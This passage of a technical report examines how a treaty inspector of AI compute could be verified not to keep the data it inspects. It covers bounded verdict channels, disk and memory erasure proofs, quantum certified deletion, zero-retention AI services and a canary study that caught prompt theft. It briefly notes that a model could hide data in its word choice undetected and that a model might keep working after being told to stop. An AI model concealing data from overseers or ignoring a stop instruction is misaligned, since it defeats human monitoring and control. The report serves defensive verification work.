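They can also loosen it by accident:

| What leaves the facility for each of 3,200 challenges | The most it can carry in total |
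|---|---|
| Yes or no, with a stop after the third failure | About 4 bytes |
| Yes or no | 400 bytes |
| One of four answers | 800 bytes |
| Yes or no, at any of 1,024 distinguishable moments | 4,400 bytes |
| A 100-word explanation | About 1.9 megabytes |

The four-answer case is realistic, since Cankaya cites a protocol, Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and replies only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Cankaya's relay can handle the problem of timing by sending out verdicts at moments the operator controls. Written explanations are the worst case, because they could carry nearly 5,000 times as much data as plain verdicts, and a model can hide data in its choice of words without making the text look odd.

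If the facility answers only "no", the inspector will want to know what went wrong. Cankaya would let the facility name the hashes of the suspicious data. The operator should check that each named hash is one the inspector challenged. A choice among 3,200 known hashes carries less than 12 bits of information, while an unchecked 256-bit value can carry 256. The two sides could then negotiate over opening just the flagged record.

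The number of alerts also needs a limit. A machine that fails on purpose sends one bit each time, so unlimited crashes, retries and alarms could add up to a message of any length.

Some disputes may need human judgement. Harack and colleagues would let an assessor read selected material inside the facility and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps by raising a flag that both sides can see from far away. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms. But the one-bit limit doesn't cover what the assessor remembers after leaving, and Harack and colleagues point out that a person's memory, unlike a computer's, can't be verifiably wiped. They suggest banning assessors from working for governments or major AI companies for some years, or in extreme cases having them live in isolation for years, which they think would be unworkable in most situations.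 If data owners have been promised that their records won't be retained, human assessors should see those records only with the owners' consent.

### Erasing memory and disks

The bound on verdicts does not apply to the records still inside the machines. Deleting a file usually removes only the entry listing its location, and the contents stay until something overwrites them.

Many organisations follow data erasure guidance from NIST, the United States standards agency. The current edition, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), replaced one from 2014. A NIST draft from July 2025 describes sanitisation as making access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". Anyone who cites this guidance to support a no-retention claim should therefore state whose efforts the erasure is meant to withstand, since a disk that is safe from a curious buyer may not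 be safe from a state laboratory.

The guidance has three levels, called clear, purge and destroy. BitRaser, which sells erasure software, says that clearing can be as simple as a factory reset on devices that offer nothing better, and that NIST warns clearing may leave data behind on modern drives. Purging is more thorough and includes commands that erase whole blocks of a drive, strong magnetic fields for magnetic disks, and destroying the key to encrypted data. NIST (2025) announced that the new edition keeps detailed advice only for destroying keys. For everything else, it refers readers to the IEEE 2883 standard, National Security Agency specifications or a standard their own organisation has approved. An assessor can therefore no longer tell which technique was used from a claim to follow NIST, and should ask for the standard and the exact method.

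Blancco, another erasure company, reports that the new edition separates verification, which confirms that erasure finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. A drive that reports success has passed only verification. NIST also now addresses how to establish trust in a vendor's implementation.

Validation is particularly hard for flash memory, which most servers use for storage. A flash drive can't overwrite data in place, so it writes the new version to a fresh block and marks the old one as invalid. Its controller hides this from the computer. The drive also has spare blocks that the computer can't address. Filling the whole drive with zeros may therefore leave old data in blocks that only the controller, or someone who removes the chips, can read. *Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that the most reliable check is to read every physical block and look for personal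 information, but rejects this as far too slow and expensive.

If a machine encrypts everything before writing it to a disk, destroying the key makes the data unreadable, and erasing a 32-byte key is much quicker than erasing a terabyte. The method fails if any data reached the disk unencrypted, if anyone copied the key, or if the key remains in memory. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020) notes that even if a key only ever exists in working memory, its deletion depends on the physical properties of the memory chips. Ordinary memory chips can keep their contents for several seconds after the power goes off, and for minutes if chilled.

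AI chips have their own memory. On NVIDIA's chips, confidential computing mode overwrites this memory when a program frees it. Gu and colleagues found that the driver sends a signed command to overwrite each piece of memory, so that an untrusted host can't tamper with the process. But if an inspection program never freed the memory holding a record, the record would remain there.

NIST wrote its erasure guidance for organisations that want to get rid of their own data. In an inspection, the party wiping the machine may want to keep the data, and it could make a copy and then follow every recommended step. A certificate listing the model, serial number and erasure method protects well against carelessness but very little against an inspector that intends to cheat.

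### Proofs of secure erasure

*Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (Perito and Tsudik, 2010) describes a way to check a device without trusting its software. Perito and Tsudik wanted to clean cheap wireless sensors that might contain malicious code. If the size of a device's memory is known, filling all of it with new data leaves no room for the old data.

In an inspection, the suspect device would be the inspector's machine, so the operator would run the test:

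1. The operator generates as much random data as the machine has memory, say 80 gigabytes, and keeps a copy.
2. The machine receives the random data and writes it over everything else.
3. The machine answers a question that it can answer only if it still has all the random data.
4. The operator works out the right answer from its own copy and compares.

Random data can't be compressed, so the machine can't store it in less space. Sending 80 gigabytes (640 gigabits) over a 100-gigabit-per-second link takes 6.4 seconds, if the memory is fast enough.

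In the simplest version, the machine sends all the random data back, which takes another 6.4 seconds. The security of this version doesn't depend on any unproven mathematics. The machine could send back a hash instead, which is shorter, but it could compute a plain hash piece by piece as the data arrived and discard each piece. Perito and Tsudik therefore use a keyed hash, with the last few bits of the random data as the key. The machine can't start computing the hash until all the data has arrived, so it has to store it all.

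They also suggest saving time by checking only some blocks, chosen at random. In their example, a sensor has failed to overwrite 1% of its 5,120 blocks, and the test checks 512 of them. They give the chance of detecting this as 99.94%, although their formula gives about 99.4%. Sampling is good at detecting malicious code of that size but poor at detecting a short text that someone has kept. If a machine with 80 gigabytes of memory had kept one gigabyte of records, 367 random checks would have a 99% chance of detecting it. If it had kept a single 4-kilobyte prompt, the same chance would require about 92 million checks. When testing for retained customer data, the machine's answer should therefore depend on its entire memory.

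### The gigabyte nobody declared

If the machine has 81 gigabytes of memory but the operator believes it has 80, it can store all 80 gigabytes of random data and still keep one gigabyte of records. No question about the random data would reveal this, because the machine has all of it and can answer correctly. The extra gigabyte could hold 250,000 records of 4 kilobytes each, or 78 days of samples.

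*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) makes this dependence explicit by defining secure erasure as a moment when the device's memory matches a value the checker holds, which must be as large as all the device's writable memory. Perito and Tsudik assume that nobody has changed the hardware, and say it would be easy to prove that such checks can't work in general if somebody has. To use a proof of erasure against a dishonest inspector, the operator would need to know exactly what is inside the machine, so the chips would still have to be verified.

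Memory can go undeclared without any intent to deceive. Flash drives have spare blocks, and network cards, switches and the chips that hold start-up software all have their own memory. The program that carries out the wipe also takes up memory. It needed only about 200 bytes of working memory on Perito and Tsudik's sensor, but a modern server also needs an operating system and drivers.

Engineers have started to test this on AI hardware. *Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, describes experiments at the engineering firm Amodo with a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and NVIDIA H200s. The Raspberry Pi test overwrote more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached drive. For NVIDIA's much larger GB200 servers, samdorey expects to leave less than about one gigabyte untouched.

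That is probably good enough for Amodo's purpose, which is to show that an operator isn't hiding AI work, but a leftover gigabyte could hold many customer prompts.

### Help from another machine

A machine could also cheat by sending the random data to a neighbour, keeping the records, and fetching whatever it needed to answer the questions. Perito and Tsudik assume that the device can't communicate with anyone except the checker, and suggest jamming its radio. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues prove that the device doesn't need to be completely isolated if communication with any outside helper is relatively slow, because the checker can then reject answers that arrive too late.

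Amodo's experiments use a method from Bursuc and colleagues in which the machine calculates the filling itself from a short random seed, so nobody has to send it over a cable. The value for memory location *n* is

L(*n*) = H(*n*, L(*p*₁), …, L(*p*ₖ))

where H is a hash function and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are earlier steps in the calculation. A machine that threw a value away would have to recalculate a long chain of others to get it back. The test is secure if

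*q* < *γ*

where *q* is the number of hashes the machine can compute before the deadline and *γ* is the smallest number it needs to recover a missing value. With a deadline of one millisecond and a processor that computes 40.9 million hashes a second, *q* is 40,900. Amodo set *γ* to 65,536.

The machine has to discard many values because they are too easy to recalculate. In one setting, filling 130 gigabytes would have taken about 61 hours because the machine had to calculate over 2,000 values for every one it kept. Splitting the memory into sections that the machine can fill in parallel made this much faster. The method is also easy to get wrong. Amodo's first published timings were too short because Amodo had left out part of the rule against easy values, and samdorey later corrected them.

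| Equipment | Where the filling comes from | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor with 644 kilobytes | Sent by radio | 59 seconds to send and 28–95 to compute the answer (measured) |
| One AI chip with 80 gigabytes | Sent at 100 gigabits a second | 6.4 seconds (calculated) |
| GB200 tray without disks | Calculated on the machine | 43 minutes (estimated) |
| GB200 system with 15 terabytes of disks | Calculated on the machine | Over 24 hours (estimated) |
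| Full rack with 500 terabytes | Sent at 400 gigabits a second | 2–3 hours to send (estimated) |

Disks are the main obstacle. Amodo's one-terabyte test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes a second, but it slowed sharply after about 12 gigabytes and averaged only about 160 megabytes a second over the whole drive.

An inspection facility can avoid much of this because it has only a few racks, it can use machines without disks, and the operator can send truly random data instead of a seed. The random data also removes a weakness in the version that calculates data from a seed. That version has a fairly thin margin, because a chip hidden by the inspector could recalculate missing values in time if it hashed two-thirds faster than the declared processor.

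All the machines have to be full at the same time, because otherwise the records could move from one to the next just ahead of the wipe. Cankaya estimates that fetching data from another server's memory takes one or two microseconds, compared with 0.07 to 0.2 for local memory, so precise timing might expose a machine that is using another's memory. Cankaya doesn't know of anyone who has demonstrated this. In a small facility, it's simpler to unplug the cables between machines before the test starts.

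*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several other protocols on small devices. One requires less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory, while others lack a security proof or a guarantee of full erasure. An assessor should ask which protocol, if any, a facility uses.

Even a perfect test cannot detect data in memory that left the building earlier, so the operator also needs an unbroken log of the hardware from the arrival of the first data to the end of the wipe. When the machines are retired, destroying their memory on site in front of both sides would deal with any hidden capacity, which no proof of erasure can do.

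### Certificates of deletion from quantum physics

Ideally, data owners would get a certificate of erasure for the data instead of the device. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam showed in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that quantum physics makes this possible in principle.

The sender encrypts a message and stores part of the information needed to decrypt it in a row of photons. Each photon carries one bit in its polarisation. The sender secretly chooses whether to encode each bit upright (vertical or horizontal) or diagonally. Measuring a photon in the way that matches its encoding reveals the bit, while measuring it in the other way gives a random result and destroys the bit. The upright photons help decrypt the message, and the diagonal ones serve as a check.

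To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon diagonally and reports the results, and the sender checks the results for the photons that were prepared diagonally. A recipient who had measured everything upright to save the message would have to guess those results. With 100 diagonal photons, the chance of guessing them all correctly is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. Broadbent and Islam prove that after a valid report, the message stays hidden even if the recipient later gets the key.

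This works because nobody can copy a photon's unknown state, whereas a recipient of ordinary data could copy it before deleting the original.

Today's data centres store ordinary bits and have no equipment that could preserve photon states throughout an inspection. The scheme needs at least one photon per bit of the message, so a 4-kilobyte prompt would need at least 32,000 photons.

Even with better equipment, the certificate would cover only a recipient who deletes the message before being able to read it. An inspection program has to read the record, and the decrypted text is ordinary data that anyone can copy. Later researchers combined certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, so that a server could compute on data it can't read and then prove that it had deleted the encrypted copy. An inspector could use this to provably delete the encrypted records that homomorphic encryption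 normally leaves behind, but it would have to run the whole inspection program on a quantum computer.

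## AI services that promise to keep nothing, and how the promise has been tested

Several AI companies already run automated checks on prompts that they promise not to keep. Nobody has built an inspection facility yet, so these services are the closest evidence we have of how reliable such a promise is.

Commercial AI services should find it easier than a treaty inspector to keep a promise not to retain data. A business customer agrees to the checks and can move to another provider, while an operator under a treaty can't choose a different inspector. An AI company also loses sales if customers catch it keeping copies. A state's inspector has no sales to lose, and the state may want a rival's secrets more than a good reputation. If commercial promises often fail, an assessor should expect an untested promise from an inspector to be even less reliable.

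### Why a safety check needs old prompts

OpenAI normally keeps logs of business customers' requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and these logs may contain prompts and answers. Approved customers can choose zero data retention (ZDR), which keeps their content out of the logs. For these customers, the company's safety software has to check each request in isolation.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains why the company no longer thinks it is enough to check each request on its own. Somebody might probe a model's safeguards repeatedly, or split a dangerous project among several accounts, and each request could look harmless. A model working on a long task might also continue after its user told it to stop. Software can detect these patterns only by comparing new requests with old ones, so somebody has to store the old ones.

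Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first required business customers to let it keep their records for 30 days if they wanted to use two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since designed systems that leave the records with the customer.

### Leaving the records with the customer

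OpenAI calls its system Private Safety Processing. The customer stores its own prompts and answers on infrastructure it controls. OpenAI's software examines related requests together, and if it finds a risk, OpenAI receives only the category and severity of the problem, while the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI's staff don't see the content unless the customer chooses to share some of it to appeal a decision or help an investigation. In August, OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

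Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September 2026. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试“私密推理* (2026), the data stays in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys, and the monitoring software sends its warnings straight to the customer, so nobody at Anthropic has to read anything. Anthropic charges nothing, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage.

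An alert that contains only a category and a severity level can't hide much stolen data. With 16 categories and four levels, each alert could carry at most six bits. But the software that produces the alert has to read the whole record first, and the customer can't tell by checking its own storage whether that software kept a copy.

"Zero retention" in these systems describes only what the AI company keeps. OpenAI requires customers who use Private Safety Processing to set up storage, so a firm that sells software to hospitals and had never kept patients' questions would have to start keeping them to use this version of zero data retention (ZDR). The archive behind the gateway has the same drawback.

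Anthropic's arrangement works when the customer wants to catch the culprit, such as a dishonest employee or a thief using a stolen account. It wouldn't work for a treaty, because the operator would be in the customer's position and is also the suspect. An inspector needs to receive the verdict directly and to know that the operator hasn't edited the stored records, which the gateway's hashes could show.

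In the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads the team that builds OpenAI's private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the remaining challenges. All three would also come up in an inspection. For example, a state that disputes a verdict must decide whether to reveal the record that would clear it.

### What zero retention leaves out

OpenAI's rules for developers list 28 endpoints, the addresses to which customers' software sends different kinds of request, and 15 of them aren't eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). Those 15 may still store customers' data when an organisation has switched ZDR on. Most of them provide features that need storage, such as uploaded files or saved conversations.

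Some data can stay on OpenAI's machines even at eligible endpoints. OpenAI may keep encrypted key-value caches, the intermediate results described earlier, on its GPU machines for up to 24 hours. If a customer runs a long request in the background, OpenAI stores the response on disk for about ten minutes. Data that a model sends to another company's tool is subject to that company's rules. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review, as the law requires.

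OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw ZDR for particular models and customers, after telling the customers in writing. One replacement, Private Retention, stores the content in encrypted logs that OpenAI manages and people review only if the law requires it. The other, Safety Retention, lets OpenAI's staff read whatever its classifiers flag, and is meant to help investigate or prevent severe risks.

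Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that ordinary ChatGPT subscribers don't get zero data retention. The Chinese company Zhipu announced its own no-retention option in September 2026, but according to 钛媒体's *智谱上线国内最严格数据保护机制*, it may still store data for 30 days or more if the law requires it or if it suspects abuse.

Most of these exceptions are reasonable, and OpenAI publishes them. But a customer who reads only the words "zero data retention" would probably guess few of them, and an inspector's promise could have similar exceptions. An assessor should ask for the full list and check how long the inspector keeps each kind of data, starting with records that the software flags, since those are the ones an inspector most wants to keep.

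### Services that shut out their own staff

Users of the systems above rely largely on the company's word about what its servers do with a prompt while answering it. OpenAI is now testing a way to reduce that reliance. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a trial with a small group of customers on 25 November. The service runs models in isolated hardware that produces attestation reports, and is supposed to prevent OpenAI from reading inputs or outputs. It is still in alpha, so there is little evidence of how well this works.

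Since 2024, Apple has run a service of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, for requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request for particular servers and uses only servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple's design removes remote login and general-purpose logging, and the servers are supposed to delete each request after answering it. Apple also publishes the software for researchers to examine and pays for reports of serious flaws. Outsiders can therefore check much of the software, but they still have to trust Apple about the hardware, because Apple designs the chips and runs the data centres.

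Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp uses confidential virtual machines and a public record of software releases. An audit by Trail of Bits led Meta to fix gaps that attestation alone would have missed, but Meta commissioned the audit, and it covered only one version of the software.

In both designs, a filter inside the protected machine could block a dangerous request but couldn't pass it to staff, which protects privacy but makes misuse harder to investigate. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that users of such services still have to trust the hardware maker, the companies that carry the network traffic and any system that monitors for abuse.

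| Service | What the software checks | What remains after a flag | Who can read it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ZDR with Private Safety Processing | Related requests together | The customer's own records; a category and severity at OpenAI | The customer | The customer's storage and alerts |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Requests, automatically | Flagged content and a sample of other requests, encrypted | Nobody at OpenAI, unless the law requires it | Mostly the written policy |
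| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Requests, automatically | Flagged content | OpenAI's reviewers | Mostly the written policy |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Stored requests, automatically | Records in the customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer's cloud account |
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Individual requests at most | Nothing, by design | Nobody at Apple, by design | Published software, attestation and a public log |
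| Meta, Private Processing | Individual requests at most | Nothing, by design | Nobody at Meta, by design | Attestation, a public log and the Trail of Bits report |

### Two million planted secrets

A customer can also test the promise without the company's help by planting a canary token (a unique fake secret) in a prompt and waiting to see whether anyone uses it.

HD Moore, the chief research officer of the security company Dragos, ran a large-scale test in 2026, sending prompts with canaries to widely used AI services between July and November. The canaries in each prompt were unique web links and working login credentials, including keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service, according to Constantin (2026) in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*. Whenever somebody opened a link or tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it had come from. Moore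 (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, reports sending two million of these prompts and finding three breached providers, as well as companies that ignored zero-data-retention (ZDR) settings.

The earliest of the three breaches began in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about theirs until Dragos told them. Real customers' requests had passed through the same systems, so the attackers had almost certainly copied those too.

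The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach. In late October, Dragos sent one provider a couple of hundred Amazon keys during a few short periods, putting each key in only one request. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods and in some cases tried the keys within hours. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so the attacker must have been copying traffic near the entrance to the provider's network.

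A protected machine that wipes its memory perfectly wouldn't have helped if the thief had already taken a readable copy where the data entered the system. An assessor who studied only the server running the model would have missed this breach.

At the other two providers, the attackers took some requests that customers had marked ZDR. Under this setting, the provider is not supposed to store a prompt, but an intruder can still copy the prompt as it arrives, even if the provider deletes everything as promised.

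Other leaks happened without a break-in, when people offering AI models at the lowest prices on an online marketplace switched on logging and collected the prompts they received. They seemed to be individuals working from home. One of them, using a Mac in France, found passwords in two prompts and typed them in by hand, and also tried several planted keys. One of those keys had reached the marketplace through an intermediary that forwarded some of its customers' traffic there without telling them.

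Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes that requests took and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. In *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), the anoni.net community emphasizes that every company along a route can read the whole prompt and answer. A no-retention promise from the first company therefore gives little protection unless it also covers the others.

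### A security monitor that kept what it read

The case closest to compute monitoring concerns a Chinese AI developer. Dragos sent its models prompts containing planted links, and between July and October the developer's systems opened the links from more than half of those prompts. For requests marked zero data retention (ZDR) or "no data collection", the share was about two-thirds, so the markings apparently made no difference. The same thing happened with American companies that hosted the developer's models, which means their customers' data was flowing back to the developer.

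The developer was apparently MiniMax. Dragos's write-up did not name the developer, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), citing Reuters, says Dragos identified MiniMax as the company whose cloud systems had exposed confidential data.

*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* recounts the explanation MiniMax published on 24 November. MiniMax's security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including some marked ZDR (zero data retention). It stored the links in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has switched this off on the routes where it confirmed the problem and has deleted the links from its logs. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

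Even if this explanation is complete, MiniMax kept part of what its customers had sent. A private link can be as sensitive as a password, because many documents open for anyone who has the link. The monitor had a legitimate purpose, which was to look for security threats, and it made a log, as such systems usually do. An inspection program does a very similar job, and its developers could easily make the same mistake.

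This explanation may be incomplete. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that unidentified parties opened the links. The Hacker News describes a program on a different cloud service that later tried to copy private code collections mentioned in the prompts, but only for this developer's models. An automatic link checker could conceivably do that, but it isn't an obvious explanation.

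Timing also helps show whether data was stored or only read. If a link is opened within a second of being sent, a live filter may have checked it and discarded it. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the MiniMax links were opened 40 to 130 hours after Dragos had sent them, so someone or something must have stored them in between.

In another case, the delay was 24 days. Someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the link's first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a copy of the full prompt.

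### What happened after the study

OpenRouter responded on 22 November. It dropped three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (providers' connections for particular models), some because Dragos had flagged them and others as a precaution. It told every customer who might have been affected. The findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers by 1 December, but Miller says they were "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala. Phala sells only services that run in TEEs. Such services carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in three is more than their share. Three cases are too few to show that TEEs make a service less safe, especially since Phala's server was running with its protection bypassed.

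Before the study, customers could tell OpenRouter to send their requests only to endpoints with ZDR status. Those providers had promised not to store data, but customers often had only the promise to rely on. OpenRouter now plans to run canary tests continually and to trace whether providers forward requests. Endpoints that lost ZDR status will have to pass checks to regain it. These changes should be a real improvement, although canary tests can miss even a provider that stores every request.

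OpenRouter's page also links to notices from affected providers. Together's notice concerns prompts that leaked in June and July 2026. Dragos didn't start until July, so part of that leak happened before any canaries were in place.

### What a canary can prove

A good canary contains a long random string that nobody could guess and that appears in only one prompt. If the string is used, somebody has read that prompt. Even one use well after the provider should have deleted the prompt means that somebody kept a copy and that the claim that no copy exists is false.

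Silence is much harder to interpret. Suppose a company keeps every prompt, and somebody tries the secret in each kept prompt with probability *u*. If these events are independent, the formula for sampling false records applies again, and the chance that *n* canaries produce at least one signal is

1 − (1 − *u*)^*n*

With *u* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, the chance that no canary produces a signal is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%, so the test has about a 95% chance of producing at least one. But if the company never uses the prompts it keeps, *u* is zero and the test can't produce a signal, however many canaries the tester sends.

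If the company keeps only a fraction *k* of its prompts, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *ku*)^*n*:

| Share of prompts kept | Chance that somebody uses a kept secret | Canaries sent | Chance of at least one signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3,000 | 3% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 300,000 | 95% |
| All | 0.001% | 3,000 | 3% |
| All | Never | Any number | 0% |

The second and fourth rows have the same result, although one company keeps 1% of its prompts and the other keeps all of them. The result depends only on *ku*, so the test can't distinguish a company that keeps little from one that keeps everything and rarely looks at it. If 3,000 canaries produce no signal, a tester can be 95% confident that *ku* is below about 0.1%, but can't infer a limit on *k* alone.

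The value of *u* depends on who has the copy. The thief in the largest breach was looking for cloud passwords and tried them eagerly, so *u* was high. For a careless company that leaves prompts in a forgotten log, *u* may be close to zero until a thief finds the log. An intelligence service might read every prompt but never try a suspicious password, because it would know the password could be a trap. Canaries therefore work best against greedy thieves and automatic link checkers, and worst against the most capable adversary.

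The calculation is also weak because it assumes that each canary is triggered independently. One thief may take thousands of canaries together, try a few, notice that the accounts are empty and leave the rest alone. The tester might then get few signals or none. Sending more canaries of the same kind wouldn't help much, but varying the type of secret probably would.

### Planting canaries in an inspection

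An operator could also use canaries to test an inspector. It would pose as a customer of its own service and send prompts that contain fake secrets. The gateway would hash this traffic with everything else, and some of the canaries would reach the inspection facility when the inspector challenged their hashes. The facility is supposed to send out only verdicts, so even one use of a canary would be a serious sign that data had leaked.

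Getting enough canaries into the facility is difficult. In the earlier example, the inspector opens 3,200 of about 17 billion requests a day. If one request in every 100 were a canary, about 32 would enter the facility each day, and reaching 3,000 would take 94 days. The operator would have to process 170 million fake requests a day. With one canary in every 10,000 requests, the same test would take about 26 years.

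A signal would also be harder to interpret than in the Dragos study, because the operator's archive contains every canary and a thief might have taken one from there. The two sides could compare canaries the inspector opened with canaries that stayed in the archive. If only the opened ones produced signals, the leak would more likely be in the facility.

But the operator knows all the canaries and which ones the inspector challenged, so it could deliberately use one the inspector had opened and accuse the inspector of stealing data. A neutral party could plant the canaries without telling the operator which requests they were, though the operator would still hold copies and might work out which ones looked fake. Canaries would probably be more useful as a reason to start an investigation than as proof of a treaty violation.

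Data owners could plant their own fake credentials in the data. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* repeats Dragos's advice that developers include fake credentials in what they send and treat any use of one as an incident. A business customer has no obvious reason to frame a treaty inspector, and it can run the test without telling anyone. If someone used a credential, the customer would learn that somebody had read its data, but not necessarily who.

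### When a court orders a company to keep data

A court can also force a company to break a deletion promise. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The *New York Times* and other publishers were suing the company over copyright and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence.

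OpenAI objected but had to comply. It could do so because its systems already stored the chats, so it only had to stop deleting them. The users who wrote the chats weren't parties to the case. The duty to preserve new chats ended that September. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that OpenAI has also had to produce 20 million user chats in the lawsuit.

The order didn't affect business customers who used ZDR endpoints, because OpenAI had no logs of their content to preserve. Never storing data therefore has a practical advantage over promising to delete it later.

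ZDR may protect less well against an order to start keeping data. When ZDR is on, OpenAI's software ignores a customer's request to store a response, but OpenAI can change that software. Its terms also allow legal exceptions. OpenAI normally keeps abuse logs for 30 days "unless longer retention is required by law", and under Private Retention, people may review the encrypted logs if the law requires it.

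Technical design can make a legal order harder to carry out secretly. If only the customer holds the keys, a court can make the AI company hand over encrypted data but must get the keys from the customer to read it. If the service runs in a TEE, the company would have to install different software to start keeping prompts, which would change the TEE's measurement of the software. Customers whose devices accept only software listed in a public log could see the new version or refuse to use it. A government that could open the hardware, or had influence over its maker, might still get around these protections.

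For an inspection, the government that could issue such an order may be the one that employs the inspector. A treaty could forbid its courts and agencies from demanding inspected data, but the other side could not directly check whether they obeyed. It is safer to keep the readable records and their keys with the operator and let no machine with memory leave the site, so that an order to preserve the inspector's files would yield only hashes and verdicts.
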